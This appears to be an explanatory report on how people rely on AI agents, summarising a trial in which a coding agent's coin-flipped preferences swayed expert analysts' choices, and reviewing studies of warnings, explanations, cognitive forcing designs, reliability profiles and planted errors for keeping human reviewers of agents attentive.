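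*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, for Anthropic, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of such choices. Fifty professionals who specialise in causal inference (working out what caused what from data) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 to analyse this advisory service for a fictional cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand the service or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions the participants faced: how to weight the farms, how to measure productivity, which statistical method to use and which farms to cover. For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according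 to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report.

Participants agreed with the agent on the four analytical decisions 86% of the time. If they had ignored it, they would have agreed about half the time, because coin flips decided which option it favoured. So about 86% chose a given option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

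| Effect of the agent's preference | Percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the analysis | +72 | Yes |
| Changing a position already taken | +53 | Yes |
| Choosing a final recommendation | +17 | No |
| Making a recommendation that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | No |

Participants who had already taken a position were much more likely to change it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed (second row). This suggests that people weren't just letting the agent decide matters they had no opinion about.

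The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, but its preferences on the analytical decisions probably influenced the recommendation too. From those preferences alone, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. They hadn't planned this analysis, and they registered their study plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. The late registration is a reason to be cautious about the borderline results, but it hardly affects a difference of 72 points.

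It's hard to call this over-reliance, because neither option was wrong. The usual measures, which track whether people accept bad advice or reject good advice, therefore don't apply. The trial instead measures influence by how much a person's choice changes when the agent's preference changes.

Strong influence can be harmless, as when an analyst who sees no reason to prefer either option takes the agent's suggestion. It does harm if an analyst adopts a measure that doesn't suit the cooperative's aims, or that she would have rejected after thinking it over. To show harm, researchers would need to know what the cooperative valued or what each analyst would have chosen with more time. The 86% figure is also a comparison with chance, and a human colleague who argued well for one side might have persuaded many of the analysts too.

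Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The trial doesn't establish the claim in KIberblick's headline that experts followed the agent without noticing. Someone who asks an analyst to justify a method normally wants reasons, and an analyst convinced by the agent's argument would naturally repeat it without saying where she heard it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or merely went along.

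An older experiment gives clearer evidence that experts can misjudge what influenced them. According to The Transmitter, researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings, which swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely denied it. Denying an influence outright is stronger evidence of being unaware of it than leaving the AI agent out of an explanation.

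In the trial, none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. With only 50 participants, however, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The report also says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the agent cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who avoided the agent to keep her judgement independent might therefore make more outright mistakes.

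In the trial, a separate coin flip for each person and decision set the agent's preference. An ordinary agent may have the same preferences whoever uses it. If analysts followed each of four such preferences 86% of the time, independently of the others, about 55% (0.86<sup>4</sup>) would make all four choices the agent preferred, compared with 1 in 16 if they chose at random. A client who hired several analysts who had all used the same agent could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

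## Which designs bring reliance closer to reliability

Confidence scores, training with deliberate failures, clearer traces and automated checks of actions can each help operators in some conditions. Designers have also tried warning people who seem to rely on an agent too much, explaining the agent's reasoning, and making people think before they accept its advice. Several other ideas have not been tested directly.

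| Design | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Warnings when someone over-relies on the agent | Tested |
| Explanations or pauses triggered by the operator's trust rating | Tested |
| Explanations of the agent's reasoning | Tested, with mixed results |
| Making people decide first or wait | Tested, with mixed results |
| Handing over only the cases the agent is unsure of | Calculated from an experiment, not tried |
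| Reliability figures for each kind of task | Indirect |
| Planted errors and review-time records in live work | Proposal, with indirect evidence |

A design can seem to work just because it makes people follow the agent less. Suppose an agent is right on 80 of 100 cases and the operator accepts every answer. If a new display makes her reject a quarter of the answers at random, she accepts 15 wrong answers instead of 20, but she also rejects 20 right ones. A good design has to reduce over-reliance without causing as much under-reliance.

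### Warnings when people rely on the agent too much

An operator who has to keep watching an agent's reliability has more work to do, which *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* gives as a reason for showing reliability information selectively. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a rule for when to show it:

over-trust: the operator chooses the agent, but she is more accurate than it is

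under-trust: the operator does the task herself, but the agent is more accurate than she is

Some designs assume that a person who chooses the agent believes it is better at the task than she is. The software then doesn't have to ask her how much she trusts the agent, but it needs estimates of her accuracy and the agent's. The assumption can be wrong, since people may choose an agent because it is faster.

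In their experiment, people flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected it for potholes, either by hand or automatically. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the reliability of automatic inspection fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed everyone this drop. In four of the five groups, people also got a cue if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The table covers the 116 people who got far enough along the route.

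| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without a cue hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder and the indicator. All four groups with cues inspected more by hand during the storm than before it, but only the group with the written warning did so significantly more than the group without a cue. The group with the written warning was also significantly better at telling potholes from intact road.

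The differences in the share of correct results weren't statistically significant, but they were about the size you'd expect from the change in behaviour. People were right on about 88% of the storm inspections they did by hand. If they left the rest to a drone that was right half the time, they should get about 58% right overall when doing 22% by hand, and about 74% when doing 63% by hand.

The warning read "This choice might not be a good idea", which comes close to telling people what to do. Okamura and Yamada didn't measure trust separately, so people may have followed the warning without changing their opinion of the drone. The researchers tested only over-reliance, so it isn't clear whether people would have gone back to automatic inspection once it was reliable again. The analysis excluded another 78 people, mostly because they had flown off the route.

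The main difficulty outside the laboratory is knowing whether the person or the agent is more accurate. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability and designed the images so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes an attempt to apply the idea to pilots supervising an aircraft that flies itself in a dogfight. The display included the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but this estimate was hard to compute and was useful only if it was reliable. The autopilot also revised its assessments several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow.

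If designers know that the agent is worse than the operator in a storm, they could switch it off during storms. A warning makes more sense when the operator may have a good reason to use the agent anyway, such as a more urgent task elsewhere.

The label "over-trust" can also depend on the designers' settings. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system that labels people's trust as they work, classified 55 of 144 steps as over-trust, 48 as under-trust and 41 as well calibrated. But the researchers set a different threshold for each scenario, and every session started with the under-trust label by design. Some people would therefore receive a cue based on these labels because of the software's starting state rather than anything they did.

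### Responding to what people say about their trust

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, 30 cases each. For each case, they gave an initial answer, saw a simulated agent's advice and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the agent from 0 to 10.

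The doctors' trust ratings were related to whether they then accepted the agent's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then had the agent explain its advice when trust was low, and give reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was high. Across several settings, with 20 or 30 people in each condition, this reduced inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance combined) by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, presumably because someone who doubts good advice learns nothing new about it by waiting.

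A high trust rating doesn't mean the next piece of advice is wrong. The well-calibrated version of the agent was right 71% of the time, so many of its warnings must have been against good advice. People also had to rate their trust after every case, which would be tiresome in a real job. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interactions alone, but they couldn't reliably tell when trust was very high or very low.

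### Explaining the agent's reasoning

Another approach, which researchers call transparency, is to show people what the agent is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen. In the US Army's squad-robot experiment, people watched a simulated infantry squad and a small robot move through a training course while looking out for targets. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening.

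In an experiment described in the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), a robot always showed its actions, the reasons for them and the outcomes it expected. In some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions. The experiment therefore compared a basic explanation with a fuller one and did not test what happens when a robot explains nothing.

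In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), people trusted a robot less after it made an error, even when it showed its full reasoning. Their ratings of its reliability slowly recovered if it made no more errors, but they remained less confident in those ratings than people who had never seen an error. Showing the full reasoning increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither the robot's transparency nor its reliability affected how many targets people found, their workload or their awareness of the situation.

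An error is evidence that a robot is unreliable, so people should trust it less afterwards. An explanation that kept their trust high could have made that trust less accurate, so this result doesn't show that transparency failed. People also only watched and rated the robot and never had to decide whether to follow it, so the experiment measured their trust but not their reliance.

Explanations can also lead people to trust an agent too much. Rodriguez (2023), in *“Good Enough” Agents*, found this in two studies of recommendation systems with 526 and 529 people. Giving people more control over the system had the same effect. Less reliable recommendations reduced the problem by leaving people to use their own judgement, but they also make the agent less useful.

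### Making people think first

People may also ignore an explanation because reading it takes effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think harder. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

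The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence score when it was unsure, and others had no AI. These are the results for picking out the ingredient:

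| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rating of the system's complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. The three designs didn't differ significantly.

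The forcing designs also barely changed overall accuracy, which rose by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the cases, so choosing correctly on 19 percentage points more of them should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% without them, apparently because they rejected more good suggestions along with the bad ones. This trade-off would be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

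Buçinca and colleagues also report that the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of the ingredient to remove rose by 21 points for people who enjoy such thinking and 17 points for the others. The harder measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, was the only one on which the first group improved significantly and the second did not.

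Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about an agent's plan. In mid-2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some people were asked what a step in the plan assumed, some what would happen if a key step changed, some both, and the rest neither.

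People who answered questions about assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than people who answered "what if" questions. But no group, including people who answered both kinds, accepted significantly fewer than people who had no questions, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance. People who answered both kinds rated the questions most helpful.

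In an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the paper also finds that the assumption questions made people less accurate than no questions did. In the same analysis, flawed plans were easier to judge than sound ones, while the unadjusted results show the opposite. This may be because the researchers accidentally reversed the outcome, in which case the adjusted analysis would favour the assumption questions.

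### Explanations that help with one task and not another

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing picture in a pattern, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six of every ten.

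On the puzzles, 20 students working alone were right 24.6% of the time. Four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer. One group saw only the answer, and the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer, or the probability the AI gave each option. The four groups' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between them, so nearly all of the benefit came from seeing the AI's answer.

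In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

The results were quite different for the 80 students who answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5:

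| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones: they accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. They were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. But they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

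One likely reason is that an explanation of a logic question is an argument in words, which the reader can check against the question, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

The tasks also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote the puzzle explanations, while a specialised image model produced the puzzle probabilities. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor guide to which answers to doubt. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of the models and explanations. Their results show that a design that works for one job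 may not work for another, but they don't show that written explanations suit every verbal task.

### Handing over the cases the agent is unsure of

An agent could also act on its own when it is confident and ask the operator when it isn't. Cohen and colleagues calculated how this might have worked on the visual puzzles, using the AI's answer if its probability was far enough above that of the next most likely option, and the student's answer otherwise. With this rule, 69.5% of the answers would have been right, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves.

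All of the gain came from accepting right answers that the students had overruled. Per 100 puzzles, the rule would have accepted about 57 of the AI's 60 right answers, compared with 45 or 46 for the students. It would have corrected 12 or 13 of the 40 wrong answers, fewer than the 15 the students corrected.

No one has shown that people would do as well under this rule. The calculation reused answers from students who had worked on every puzzle while seeing the AI's answer and probabilities. People who received only the hardest puzzles might lose practice on the easier ones, or they might concentrate better with fewer to solve. The rule would probably have passed few of the AI's mistakes to people on the LSAT questions, where the AI was often confident and wrong.

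Coding agents such as Claude Code already stop to ask questions, but Anthropic's records don't show whether users catch more errors as a result.

### Reliability figures for each kind of task

An agent's statements about its own confidence can be wrong, so someone else could measure its record on different kinds of work. Rabanser and colleagues propose a profile with twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The measure of consistency for a task that the agent attempts several times is

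consistency = (2 × share of successful attempts − 1)²

Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds on half of its attempts at every task. Both are right 50% of the time, but the first agent's consistency is 1 and the second's is 0. An operator can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent, but she has to check everything the inconsistent one does.

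Robustness is the agent's success rate in changed conditions divided by its normal success rate. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally but 60% when the user words the instructions differently, its robustness to wording is 60/80, or 0.75. Other tests cause tool failures or change date formats. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters, such as catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They found only small improvements in overall reliability across about two years of model releases.

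Rabanser and colleagues tested only the agents, so they did not measure how people would use the profiles. There is indirect evidence that such information can help, since performance in Fan and colleagues' simulated command teams depended partly on whether operators knew how reliable their agents were. But displaying reliability may not be enough, because people without a cue in the drone experiment largely ignored an accurate reliability indicator.

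Profiles also take work to produce and maintain. Testers have to run each task several times, and a new model or a change in the agent's tools can make the results outdated. A company's tasks may differ from those in a public test. The company could get more relevant figures by recording how often reviewers find errors in each kind of job, but only if the reviewers find most of the errors.

### Planted errors and review times

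In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that organisations measure how well people supervise agents during live work. They mainly suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and recording how long reviewers take, how often they overrule the agent and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. A reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or more training.

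Review times are hard to interpret without planted errors. If a reviewer's average time falls from 40 seconds to 15 while her approval rate stays the same, she may have stopped reading or learned where to look. If she still catches planted errors as often as before, she has probably become more efficient. Similarly, someone who overrules an agent less often may have become careless or may be using a better agent.

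Planted errors give a useful estimate of a reviewer's detection rate only after many reviews. If an organisation plants an error in one of every 50 items, a reviewer will see 20 planted errors in 1,000 reviews. A reviewer who catches 12 of them has a measured detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing that to about ten points either way would take roughly 5,000 reviews. The organisation could get an estimate sooner by combining results from several reviewers, but it wouldn't know which of them needed help.

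Planting errors also changes the reviewer behaviour it is meant to measure. If one request in 1,000 is really harmful and the organisation plants another 20, reviewers see harmful-looking requests about 21 times as often. This may keep them alert, since people refused far more bad requests in experiments where such requests were common. But their detection rate would then be weak evidence of how well reviewers do where no errors are planted. The organisation must also ensure that a missed planted error does no damage, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of an approval prompt.

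Anthropic's study shows that a planted command can reveal careless approval, but it didn't test whether planting commands regularly makes people more careful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed more silent defects after learning how their earlier solutions had turned out. This suggests that telling reviewers what they missed could help, at least for a while.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge employees' performance. People may also learn to satisfy the measures without doing the work. For example, a reviewer who knows that her manager tracks review times can leave each request open for 30 seconds before approving it.

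They therefore also recommend changing reviewers' incentives by removing targets that reward output volume and barring people from approving work if they benefit from its approval.
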